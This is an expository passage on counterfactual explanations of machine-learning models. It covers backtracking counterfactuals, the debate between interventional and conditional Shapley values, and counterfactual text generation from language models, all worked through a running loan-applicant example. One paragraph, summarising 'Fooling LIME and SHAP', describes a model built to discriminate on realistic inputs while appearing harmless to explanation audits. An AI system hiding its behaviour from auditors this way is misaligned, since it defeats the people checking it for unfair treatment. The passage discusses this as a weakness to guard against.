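Kladny and colleagues consider the thin bright digits a weakness of intervention for learning about the causal relations behind the data. But a thin bright digit is the right answer for somebody who wants to know what turning up the brightness would do. DeepBC also depends on having the correct causal graph. When they retrained it with the arrow between thickness and brightness reversed, its answers about thickness began to vary with the closeness rule, which doesn't happen with the correct graph. They also applied DeepBC to CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for age, gender, beard and baldness, to look for counterfactuals that change only a few variables.

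### When backtracking includes intervention

Every interventional answer is also a backtracking answer if the model's causal map is invertible, meaning that each setting of the variables comes from exactly one setting of the background. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025) prove this in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* by computing the result of the intervention and running the map backwards to find the background that would have produced it. With that background, the original equations give the same result without any intervention.

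A small model from *Backtracking Counterfactuals* shows how this works:

$$X=U_X,\qquad Y=X+U_Y,\qquad Z=X+Y+U_Z$$

We observe $X=1$, $Y=2$ and $Z=2$, so the background values are 1, 1 and −1. Setting $Y$ to 3 by intervention leaves $X$ at 1 and raises $Z$ to 3. Backtracking gives the same result if $U_Y$ is 2 and the rest of the background stays the same. But $Y$ would also have been 3 if $U_X$ had been 2, and then $X$ is 2 and $Z$ is 4. A closeness rule that treats changes in $U_X$ and $U_Y$ as equally likely raises both by 0.5, which gives $X=1.5$ and $Z=3.5$. The theorem guarantees that the interventional answer is among the possible backtracking answers, but the closeness rule may select another one.

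The theorem does not apply to Structure B because its map is not invertible. Intervening on Ana's income gives her a low-paid occupation, a high income and low savings. Her income has no background variable of its own that could change while her occupation stays the same, so no values of $C$ and $U$ produce this combination and there is no background to recover.

To repair this, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers suggest giving each equation a switch that either leaves the equation alone or sets its variable to a chosen value. The switch counts as a background variable. In structure B, Ana's high income could then come from a different occupation or from the switch, which we might interpret as a raise in her present job. If we weight the two causes equally and ignore cases where both occur, her probability of approval is half of 0.78, or 0.39. Other weights give probabilities from 0 to 0.78.

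Fatemi and colleagues also propose a search, BRACE, that minimises the distance between inputs plus $\lambda$ times the distance between backgrounds. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the search of Wachter and colleagues, and a very large $\lambda$ gives DeepBC. They compared these methods, along with causal recourse, on German credit data. One applicant, a 24-year-old woman who wanted to borrow \$4,308 over 48 months, counted as high-risk.

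| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | \$4,308 | 48 | \$90 |
| Nearest input, and causal recourse | 24 | \$4,308 | 32.8 | \$131 |
| BRACE, $\lambda=1.2$ | 24 | \$3,736 | 33.3 | \$112 |
| DeepBC | 27.2 | \$2,727 | 35.7 | \$76 |

Fatemi and colleagues argue that BRACE's answer is more practical than the nearest input because the monthly payment rises less. DeepBC does even better by that measure, because its loan amount divided by its number of months is lower than the original payment. They object that DeepBC changes every feature they allowed to vary, and an applicant can't decide to be three years older. So the monthly payment doesn't determine whether advice is useful. An imagined background can serve as advice only if the person can bring about the changes it describes.

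### Restricting what may vary

The three cases computed for Ana differ in which background variables may change. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, make this choice explicit. The analyst first picks a scope, the set of background variables that may differ in the imagined case. The analyst holds all the others at their actual values, whereas a distance penalty would only discourage changes to them. The closeness rule then applies only within the scope.

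They return to the model with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ and again ask what would have happened if $Y$ had been 3. Their closeness rule draws each imagined background value from a bell curve centred on the actual one.

| Scope | $X$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| $U_Y$ | 1 | 3 |
| $U_X$ | 2 | 4 |
| $U_X$ and $U_Y$ | average between 1 and 2 | average between 3 and 4 |
| all three | same average | same average, but more spread out |
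| $U_Z$ | antecedent impossible | antecedent impossible |

With the scope $U_Y$, the answer matches the intervention. Including all three variables adds needless uncertainty about $Z$, because changing $U_Z$ does not help make $Y$ equal 3. In the third row, the averages depend on the relative widths of the two bell curves. The averages are close to 1 and 3 if $U_X$ rarely changes, and close to 2 and 4 if $U_Y$ rarely changes.

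De Aguas and Jullum also applied the method to UCI Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. Their classifier used education, type of employer, weekly hours and occupation, and it classified 79% of new cases correctly. For people it placed below the threshold, they asked what else would have been different if it had placed them above.

One scope contained only the background variable for education. With that variable redrawn independently, education was higher in 99.6% of the imagined cases with a favourable prediction, averaged over people. Hours were also higher in 76.6% of them, and occupation was different in 63.3%. The background variables for hours and occupation could not change, but education affects both features in the fitted causal model. Leaving a feature's background variable out of the scope therefore doesn't ensure that the feature,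 such as an applicant's occupation, stays the same.

### Choosing the closeness rule

The strictness of the closeness rule made a large difference in the same experiment. De Aguas and Jullum set it with a number $\rho$, where 0 means an independent redraw and 1 means no change. They computed the average probability of a favourable prediction for 200 people who had actually received an unfavourable one:

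| Scope | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 0.076 | 0.032 |
| All four features used by the classifier | 0.082 | 0.041 |
| Whole background | 0.089 | 0.051 |

The data give no reason to prefer one column over the other, because they contain one outcome for each person and never the outcome that the same person would have had under a different background. Kladny and colleagues note that they have to specify the closeness rule themselves, while their networks learn the equations from data. Fatemi and colleagues consider dependence on this choice the main drawback of the original definition, although BRACE still needs two distances and a value for $\lambda$.

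The interventional reading also needs assumptions that the data can't supply, as Ana's range from 0.78 to 0.89 showed, but the equations and the probabilities of the background variables are enough. Backtracking needs more than these, and its answer can even depend on how we label the background. If we describe Ana's savings by $U^2$ and adjust the thresholds to match, every interventional answer stays the same. But distances between background values change, so a rule based on distance may give a different backtracking answer.

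De Aguas and Jullum reply that when no rule is clearly right, we should report the answers for a range of rules. This works well for Ana. Suppose the rule treats $C$ and $U$ separately and leaves the distribution of $U$ across all applicants unchanged. Let $q$ now be the share of applicants whose actual $U$ is below 0.1 and whose imagined $U$ is below 0.8. The formula behind the interventional range, $(0.8-q)/0.9$, still applies and gives the same limits, 0.78 and 0.89. The upper limit requires everyone with an actual $U$ below 0.1 to have an imagined $U$ of 0.8 or more, which is not close to their actual value. If people with a low actual $U$ are at least as likely as anyone else to have an imagined $U$ below 0.8, the range shrinks to between 0.78 and 0.80.

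Requiring the distribution to stay unchanged is an extra assumption. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* states that this requirement is equivalent to symmetry, meaning that moving from $u$ to $u^*$ has the same weight as moving back. The paper's example contradicts this, because its background variables have variance 1 and its symmetric bell-curve rule adds to that variance.

The range of answers is much wider in the Adult experiment, and reporting it gives readers reason not to trust any single figure. De Aguas and Jullum also measured how much could be known without the pairing of actual and imagined cases. They asked how often a person with an unfavourable prediction would have had at least a bachelor's degree if the prediction had been favourable. In 16 of the 18 combinations of scope, closeness rule and sex they tried, the separate totals for actual and imagined cases were consistent with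 any answer from 0 to 1. Adding the probability that the actual prediction was unfavourable and the imagined one favourable reduced the typical range to a width of 0.12. But that probability came from the closeness rule, so the narrower range still depends on that rule.

One can also specify the pairing directly, without causal equations. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, define a single probability distribution over pairs of actual and imagined outcomes. In their example, students may attend a revision class and then pass or fail an exam. Each student has one of four outcomes in the actual case and one of four in the imagined case, so the distribution is a table with sixteen entries. Of all students, 17% skip the class and fail. The table gives probability 0.01 to the pair in which such a student attends and passes in the imagined case, and 0.04 to the pair in which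 the student attends and fails. If we had observed a student who skipped and failed attending instead, the probability of a pass would have been $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$, compared with a pass rate of 0.62 among all students.

The 0.2 is not the effect of making the student attend. Park and colleagues add a separate set of probabilities for interventions. For Ana, such a table would pair each combination of income and savings with every other combination. The loan files could supply the row totals, and also the column totals if we assume the imagined population looks like the real one. Those totals are consistent with any probability of approval from 0 to 1, so the lender would have to choose the entries that decide her case.

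## Dependent features: intervene on one or condition on it

A partial antecedent leaves some features open, so judging it requires deciding what happens to those features. Machine-learning researchers have debated this mostly for another kind of explanation, which scores each feature for its part in a prediction. The score for Ana's income measures how much of the gap between her prediction and the average prediction is due to her income. Computing it requires working out what the model would predict if only some of her features were known. Some researchers do this by intervening on the known features, and others by conditioning on them.

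### Sharing out a prediction

The usual scores are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let the players join one at a time, note how much the winnings rise when each one joins, and average over every possible order. For a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. With $n$ features, and $v(T)$ for the value of a set of features $T$, the score of feature $j$ is

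$$\phi_j=\sum_{T\not\ni j}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $T$ come before $j$. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) lists the four conditions that only this rule satisfies. The scores add up to the total, equal contributors get equal scores, a player who never contributes gets zero, and the scores for a combination of games are the same combination of the scores for each game.

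None of this settles what $v(T)$ should be. A model that takes income and savings can't run on income alone, so one has to average over the missing feature. Write $x_T$ for the person's known values and $X_{\bar T}$ for the missing features. The interventional version draws the missing values from the whole population, whatever the known ones are:

$$v(T)=E\bigl[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\bigr]$$

The conditional version draws them only from people who share the known values:

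$$v(T)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_T=x_T\bigr]$$

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's SHAP, the software that made these scores popular, involves both. In 2017 they defined the scores by the conditional formula, but because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with independent draws.

### A lender that looks only at income

Suppose a second lender serves the same applicants but approves anyone with a high income and ignores savings. Counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, its average output is 0.5. It refuses Ana, so there is a gap of −0.5 to share out between her low income and her low savings. The formula needs four values:

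| What is known about Ana | $v$ with independent draws | $v$ by conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| her low income | 0 | 0 |
| her low savings | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. An income drawn from the whole population is high with probability 0.5, but among applicants with low savings that probability is only about 0.18. This is because 0.55 of all applicants have low savings, and 0.10 have both low savings and a high income.

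With two features there are two orders, so each score is an average of two changes. With independent draws,

$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0.5)+(0-0.5)\bigr]=-0.5,\qquad \phi_S=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.5)+(0-0)\bigr]=0$$

By conditioning,

$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0.5)+(0-0.18)\bigr]\approx-0.34,\qquad \phi_S=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.18-0.5)+(0-0)\bigr]\approx-0.16$$

Conditioning attributes nearly a third of the refusal to Ana's savings, even though savings are not an input to this model. It does so because her low savings are evidence that her income is low.

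The two methods agree for Ana's original lender, which requires both high income and high savings. A low value for either feature guarantees a refusal, whichever method fills in the other, so both methods attribute −0.2 of the −0.4 gap to each feature.

### Inputs as causes of the output

Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In their example, two yes-or-no features always match, and the model returns the value of the first. The conditional formula gives the second feature half the credit.

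Janzing and colleagues argue that anyone asking how an algorithm responds should treat its inputs as the causes of its output and set their values. Setting the income field doesn't change the savings field, so the expected output is exactly the average over savings values drawn independently of income. On this view, the quantity Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation was the right one, and Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP by replacing it.

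Shapley's conditions guarantee zero for a player who never contributes, which seems to rule out any credit for Ana's savings, since the lender's calculation doesn't use them. Janzing and colleagues explain that the guarantee applies to the game $v$, not the model $f$. Learning that Ana's savings are low moves $v$ from 0.5 to 0.18, so savings do contribute to the conditional game.

Defenders of conditioning can accept all this and still find the score useful. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on 25,535 people in an American health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditioning gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. They suggest that this could expose a model that still depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates after the feature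 has been removed, though they acknowledge that an ordinary analysis of correlations could do the same. Either way, it would be wrong to tell Ana that the income-only lender refused her partly because of her savings, since changing her savings entry could not have changed the decision.

### Running the model where no data lie

Independent draws combine one person's income with another's savings. Only 5% of the lender's applicants have low income and high savings, but 22.5% of the combinations would. When features are more closely linked, many combinations may describe nobody. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, object that the scores then rest on predictions for unrealistic cases and may be very misleading, even for a simple linear model.

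Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) extend this objection in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Training controls a model's behaviour only where there are data, and a neural network may do anything elsewhere. Two models can therefore make the same decisions about all real people and still get different interventional scores. In structure B, for example, occupation and income always coincide, so a lender with just those two fields could switch from using income to using occupation without changing any decision. The interventional score would move all the credit from income to occupation, whereas conditioning would split it equally both before and after the switch.

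Frye and colleagues demonstrated this on census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction on 98.5% of the data. The interventional score for sex fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional scores were similar for both. They conclude that the interventional score hides a remaining bias.

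If the second network barely responds to the sex field, a score of zero describes that correctly, and any remaining difference between men and women comes through the other fields. An auditor would be mistaken only if they took the zero to mean that the network's decisions don't differ by sex.

This reply fails when a model is designed to deceive. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can discriminate when its inputs are realistic and behave innocuously when they are not, so that scores computed largely from unrealistic inputs look harmless. Such a model responds to the sensitive field whenever a real person applies, but averaging over independent draws hides that response.

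Frye and colleagues' best evidence comes from a test where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 numbers. In an ordinary row, all the numbers lie near 0 or all lie near 1. In the 1% of rows that are outliers, the first five numbers lie near the opposite value from the rest. They then fitted a model that identified every outlier correctly, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five highest scores. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong with minimal noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

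The interventional scores fail here because mixing numbers from different rows produces new outliers. The model behaves correctly on the mixed rows, which do break the pattern, but those rows are a poor baseline for explaining why this row is unusual. The experiment shows that independent draws can supply the wrong comparison, which is a serious fault in an explanation, but it doesn't show that one should stop setting inputs.

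Conditioning has its own practical difficulty. We can read any conditional probability off Ana's four-row table, but with many features, or with incomes in pounds, hardly any applicant matches another exactly. Olsen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to average over similar people. They note that the looser the standard of similarity, the more this method breaks the dependence between features, until it amounts to independent draws when everybody counts as similar.

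### Tests that assume their answer

Both sides have run experiments, but most of these can't settle the dispute. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Independent draws gave much smaller errors than conditioning. But for a linear model, the interventional formula gives exactly that quantity, so conditioning was very unlikely to do better.

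Aas and colleagues treated the conditional values as the truth. In simulations with three correlated features and a linear model, their methods came closer to those values than independent draws did once the correlation exceeded 0.05. This comparison, too, measures how well each method matches a target chosen in advance. They acknowledge that explanations of predictions generally have no ground truth.

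Chen and colleagues propose that the choice depends on the goal. Someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves should intervene, and someone who wants to use the model to learn about the world should condition. They support this with an example of each.

The loan case uses records from LendingClub, an online lender, and a logistic regression that predicts default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by score and then set them to the population average one by one, up to ten features. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed by arithmetic, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, so resetting one field and leaving the rest alone changes them by exactly the amount the interventional score measures. The test confirms that the score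 describes what happens when somebody edits the form, but it is not evidence about what happens when an applicant's actual circumstances change.

In the other case, from biology, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because conditioning gives some credit back to genes the lasso had dropped.

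Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, also helped interventional scores recover more of the 40 genes. This worked about as well as using conditional scores with the lasso, even though the case was meant to favour conditioning. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating what the conditional scores required took six hours on a laptop.

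### Evidence about the world is not yet a cause

A researcher who conditions to learn about the world can still misread the result. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. Suppose the reading is 129. That is what one would expect from a healthy person after 110 grams of carbohydrate, or from a diabetic after 10. Given the reading, then, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and conditional scores give a large breakfast a negative value. Anyone who took this to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes would be badly wrong, since breakfast and diabetes are independent in this example.

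Martin and Haufe still condition on the feature they are scoring, but they intervene on the features that form its context. Setting the glucose reading by intervention removes its dependence on breakfast and diabetes, so the reading no longer links the two and breakfast gets a score of zero.

Their scores concern the disease itself, not a given model's output. A good diagnostic model *should* lower its estimate when the breakfast field goes up, to correct the glucose reading for what the patient ate, so a negative score for a large breakfast would be correct for that model.

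### Letting effects reach the other features

*Causal Shapley Values* includes the causal relations among real features, which Janzing and colleagues leave out of the calculation. Its value function is the model's expected output after a world-level intervention, averaged over the population.

At the income-only lender it changes nothing. Savings don't affect income in structure A or structure B, so Ana's savings get zero in both. To see a difference we need a third lender that approves anyone with high savings and ignores income. It approves 45% of applicants and refuses Ana, which leaves −0.45 to share out:

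| How the missing feature is filled in | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| independent draws | 0 | −0.45 |
| conditioning | −0.175 | −0.275 |
| causal, structure A | −0.175 | −0.275 |
| causal, structure B | 0 | −0.45 |

In structure A, a low income cuts the chance of high savings from 0.45 to 0.1, so the causal score for income includes an effect that passes through savings. In structure B, income has no such effect, so it gets no credit for one. Conditional scores are the same in both structures, and so are scores from independent draws. The causal scores differ, but only because someone supplied the causal structure.

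In structure A, the formula averages over both orders, including the one where we set savings before income. We could instead allow only the order that puts causes before effects, which gives income −0.35 and savings −0.10. *Causal Shapley Values* says the choice depends on the context, and notes that people sometimes assign most of the blame to whatever came first in a chain of events.

The paper argues against independent draws using the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature. The model makes the same prediction for a 13-degree day in autumn and one in winter, and independent draws produce the same explanation for both. But 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter, and people usually explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. This objection is reasonable if the question is why rentals are higher than usual for the season. But the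 model doesn't use the season, so the two days are alike for someone checking the model.

### The debate in 2026

Olsen and colleagues called the choice between the two versions an ongoing debate in 2023, and it remains unsettled. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey whose literature search closed in April 2025, conclude that no scoring method is free of assumptions. They ask researchers to report which value function they used, as part of a ten-item checklist. This is close to Chen and colleagues' position, but it makes whoever publishes the scores responsible for stating the choice. Sarpong and Commey also state that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. That is true for models in general, but the versions can still agree for a particular model and person when features are dependent, as Ana's equal scores at her original lender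 show.

The choice matters for newer uses of the scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes to test whether a model treats groups equally by comparing the explanations of its predictions instead of the predictions. A second model, the "inspector", predicts a person's group from the Shapley values of the features. If the inspector does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

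Among the income-only lender's high-income applicants, the conditional score for savings is 0.19 for people with high savings and −0.16 for people with low savings. If one group tends to save less than another at the same income, an inspector could use those scores to tell the groups apart, even though the lender treats applicants with equal incomes identically. The interventional scores for savings are always zero here, so they couldn't be used this way. An accusation of unequal treatment could therefore depend on which type of score the software is set to compute.

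### From scores to single sentences

An interventional score is built from counterfactuals. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows that it is an average of simpler scores, each comparing the person with one other person, called the baseline. At Ana's original lender, a comparison with an applicant who has high income and high savings gives −0.5 to each of her features. A comparison with anyone else gives zero, because the model refuses them too. Since 40% of applicants have high income and high savings, each feature's average score is −0.2.

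Each comparison involves putting some of the baseline's values into Ana's form and running the model. The result is a true counterfactual with a complete antecedent, such as "had her income been high and her savings low, the model would have refused her". Averaging these results loses information, so Ana can't tell from the −0.2 for income that changing her income field alone would have made no difference.

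The choice of baseline also changes the question. In the same paper, a model predicts a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within fifteen years. When the baseline is the general population, most of the attribution goes to his age and sex. When the baseline is other older men, none goes to his sex, less goes to his age, and much more goes to his physical activity. A counterfactual explanation avoids averaging over a group by comparing the input with one specific alternative.

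If a counterfactual sentence fixes the whole input, the dispute over scores doesn't affect whether it is true, because no feature is missing and both value functions equal the model's output on the stated row. The dispute does matter when the antecedent fixes only some of the features, and there is then a third option. Consider "had Ana's savings been high, the income-only lender would have approved her". Conditioning on high savings gives an approval probability of 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, even though the model ignores savings. Drawing an income independently of savings gives 0.5. Intervening on Ana's savings gives 0, because her income stays low.

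The interventional score therefore differs from the interventional reading of a sentence. The score treats Ana's income as unknown and replaces it with a random applicant's, whereas the sentence is about Ana, so whatever the intervention doesn't affect stays as it was. The probabilistic reading doesn't have to give 0.89 either. Edgington would keep the fact that Ana's income was low, because Ana's savings didn't cause it, and would also get 0.

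Methods that look for a sufficient reason must still choose between intervening and conditioning, because they deliberately leave the other features unspecified. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck's method looks for a few features that make the decision very probable. At the income-only lender, the probability of refusal given low savings is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, so conditioning would make low savings a sufficient reason at a threshold of 80%. If income is drawn independently of savings, the probability is 0.5, which is below the threshold.

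The objection about unrealistic inputs applies here too, but less strongly. A counterfactual about an impossible row can be true of the model, but it is poor evidence of how the model treats real people, and a lender could choose such rows deliberately to hide that treatment. Reporting only realistic alternatives addresses this problem and doesn't require conditioning. In Frye and colleagues' outlier example, setting the first five numbers to match the other fifteen produces an ordinary row. The resulting counterfactual, "had these five numbers been like the rest, the model would not have flagged it", gives the explanation that the interventional scores often missed.

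## Randomly sampled outputs: what a language model would have said

Suppose Ana's lender replaces its two-feature rule with a language model. A clerk types her details into a prompt, and the model replies "refuse" or "approve". The prompt is the model's whole input, so "had the prompt been this other text" is a complete antecedent. A complete antecedent determined the output of the earlier loan models because each input had only one possible output, but a language model can give different replies to the same prompt.

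A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, a neural network turns the text so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one at random and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature zero, the model is at least approximately deterministic, so one run on the new prompt gives the counterfactual output. Above zero, the output also depends on the random numbers used in sampling. The counterfactual's antecedent mentions only the prompt, so someone has to decide whether the imagined run keeps the random numbers from the actual one.

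Suppose Ana's prompt gave "refuse" a probability of 0.6 and "approve" 0.4, and the sampler drew "refuse". If she had asked for a larger loan, the probabilities would have been 0.7 and 0.3. With a fresh draw, the model would have refused her with probability 0.7. But one could also argue that with the same randomness as before, it would certainly have refused her, since "refuse" would have become more likely.

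### Attaching the luck to the tokens

The second answer treats the luck as something that can stay the same while the prompt changes. Two groups worked out how to do this independently. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, changed the text, while Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, mostly changed the model. Both use the Gumbel-max trick, an established way of drawing an item from a list of probabilities. One takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a separate random number to each, and picks the token with the largest total:

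$$t=\arg\max_{v}\bigl[\log p(v)+u(v)\bigr]$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. The random numbers $u(v)$ come from the Gumbel distribution, in which a number falls below $z$ with probability $e^{-e^{-z}}$. With this distribution, each token $v$ is chosen with probability exactly $p(v)$. The numbers $u(v)$ are now the only source of randomness, so once they are fixed, the prompt determines the text. These numbers are the background variables of a structural causal model, so Pearl's three steps apply.

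Chatzi and colleagues run the sampler themselves, so they can record the luck. They store the state of the random number generator at every step, change the prompt or a word in the output, and regenerate the rest with the same random numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues also handle existing text for which nobody recorded the numbers. They recover a possible set of numbers for each position as follows:

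1. Run the original model on the preceding text to get every token's log probability.
2. Draw a total for the token that actually appeared, using the Gumbel distribution.
3. Draw a total for each other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its log probability, and cut off so that it can't exceed the winner's total.
4. Subtract each token's log probability from its total. What remains is its random number.

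They then change the model and generate the text again with these numbers, drawing new ones only if the new text is longer than the original. Many sets of numbers could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactual texts.

For Ana, suppose that "refuse" gets a total of 0.5 and "approve" gets −0.2. Subtracting the log probabilities, −0.51 and −0.92, leaves random numbers of 1.01 and 0.72. With the larger loan in the prompt, the totals become 0.65 and −0.49, so the output is still "refuse". Any other random numbers that fit the original refusal would give the same result, because the new prompt raises the total for "refuse" and lowers the total for "approve".

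This is an instance of counterfactual stability, under which another token can replace the sampled one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor, or shrunk by a smaller one, than the sampled token's.

Suppose instead that the new prompt gives Ana a high income, and the probability of refusal drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The model approves 70% of the time on that prompt. Half of the random draws that produced a refusal at 0.6 produce an approval here, so the method gives Ana a 0.5 chance of approval. If the sampler had originally drawn "approve", approval would be certain under the new prompt too. Averaging over both actual outcomes gives $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times1=0.7$. Reusing the random draw therefore changes the answer for an individual run but leaves the overall approval rate the same.

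### Changing a name, a word or a sex

Chatzi and colleagues tried their method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, the original story is about Captain Lyra, who reaches a golden island and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random draws, the new story departed from the original after a few tokens. With the original draws, it followed the original for several sentences, but the name change had shifted the probabilities enough to produce a different ending, in which Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back.

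They also took the models' answers to 2,000 questions and replaced one random token in each, once in the first half and once in the second. They then regenerated the text after that token and compared it with the original by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. For both models, reusing the original random draws gave texts closer to the original than making new draws did. This was largely to be expected, since reusing the draws makes the tokens sampled the first time more likely to be chosen again.

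In another experiment, the models invented census records, then regenerated the later entries after each person's sex or race was changed. Llama produced 114 usable records. Most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. But the median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing medians would have missed the effect. An auditor could estimate the same average difference by changing the sex and rerunning the model with new random draws. Reusing the original draws removes much of the chance variation between each pair of runs, so the difference should be detectable with fewer pairs.

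### What an edited model would have written

Researchers sometimes edit a trained model to change a single fact or tendency, and they want everything else to stay the same. Comparing ordinary samples from before and after the edit is a poor test of this, because two samples from the *same* model usually differ. If researchers reuse the same random numbers for both samples, an unedited model reproduces its text exactly, so any difference comes from the edit.

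Ravfogel and colleagues used MEMIT, a method that makes a small change to a model's weights, to make the older model GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome and, in a second edit, koalas in New Zealand. They had the original model continue 500 openings taken from Wikipedia, recovered the random draws behind each continuation, and used them to generate what the edited model would have written. Few of these sentences concerned museums or koalas, but the edit distance between the two versions was still 10–15% of the text. MEMIT was the most precise of the methods they tested, which included steering a model's internal states and training it to follow instructions. Part of the difference between the two versions arises because one changed token alters the probabilities of all the later ones.

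They also looked at 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. For example, the original model had written that Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, while the edited model would have written that Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108.

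The 45.4% probably overstates how often the edit would fail on a fresh run, with the edited model still naming Paris. All 75 sentences came from random draws that favoured "Paris", and the method reuses those draws for the edited model.

### Models that behave alike and disagree

The Gumbel-max trick is one of many ways to draw tokens with the right probabilities, and another way can give different counterfactuals. One alternative puts the vocabulary in a fixed order, gives each token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains a random number. The counterfactuals then depend on the order of the vocabulary, which is arbitrary. When Chatzi and colleagues tried this sampler, its counterfactual texts were less similar to the originals than those from the Gumbel-max sampler, but more similar than texts generated with new random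 numbers.

Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), shows how far such models can disagree. Imagine a very simple language model with two possible prompts and two possible answers. It answers "yes" with probability 0.3 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second (Beckers leaves the numbers general). A deterministic account must say, for each setting of the luck, what the model would answer to both prompts. Two accounts fit:

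| What the luck settles | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" to the first prompt only | 0.3 | 0 |
| "yes" to the second prompt only | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "yes" to both | 0 | 0.3 |
| "no" to both | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose the model answered "yes" to the first prompt. The first account gives a probability of 1 that it would have answered "no" to the second prompt, and the second account gives a probability of 0. No amount of prompting could show which account is right, because both imply the same answer rates. The lender's files likewise could not settle the question about Ana's savings.

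The full range from 0 to 1 is possible only when the two "yes" probabilities sum to at most 1. When Ana's chance of refusal rises from 0.6 to 0.7, at least half of the random draws that led to the refusal must lead to a refusal again, so the deterministic accounts give between 0.5 and 1. The Gumbel method gives 1, the top of that range.

Ravfogel and colleagues concede that other choices are possible, but they give a reason for theirs. Suppose each option has a fixed score, and the model adds independent noise from one common distribution to each score and picks the option with the highest total. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise reproduces the probabilities of a language model. Psychologists and economists have long described human choices this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues explicitly appeal to that precedent, though it gives no evidence about how any sampler works.

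### Rerunning the model

Beckers proposes to drop the hidden luck. He represents a language model as a *nondeterministic* causal model, in which causes fix only the probabilities of their effects. On his account, we learn from an actual run only that these causes had this result, not what different causes would have produced. So a variable keeps its actual value in the imagined case if all its causes are the same. Otherwise it takes a value according to its ordinary probabilities, given the changed causes.

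He proves that for a language model this amounts to running it again. Each token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. If the prompt is different, every later token has different causes, so none keeps its actual value. Multiplying the ordinary probabilities of the tokens then gives

$$P^*(y^*\mid y,x,x^*)=P(y^*\mid x^*)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the actual prompt and output, and the left-hand side is the probability that the output would have been $y^*$ if the prompt had been $x^*$. The actual output $y$ has no effect on the answer. For Ana's larger loan, the probability of refusal is 0.7, whatever the sampler drew the first time.

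The proof relies on each token depending on all the preceding text. In a system where the next state depends only on the present one, an imagined run could reach a state that the actual run also passed through. From there, the two runs would have the same causes, and rerunning would no longer be enough.

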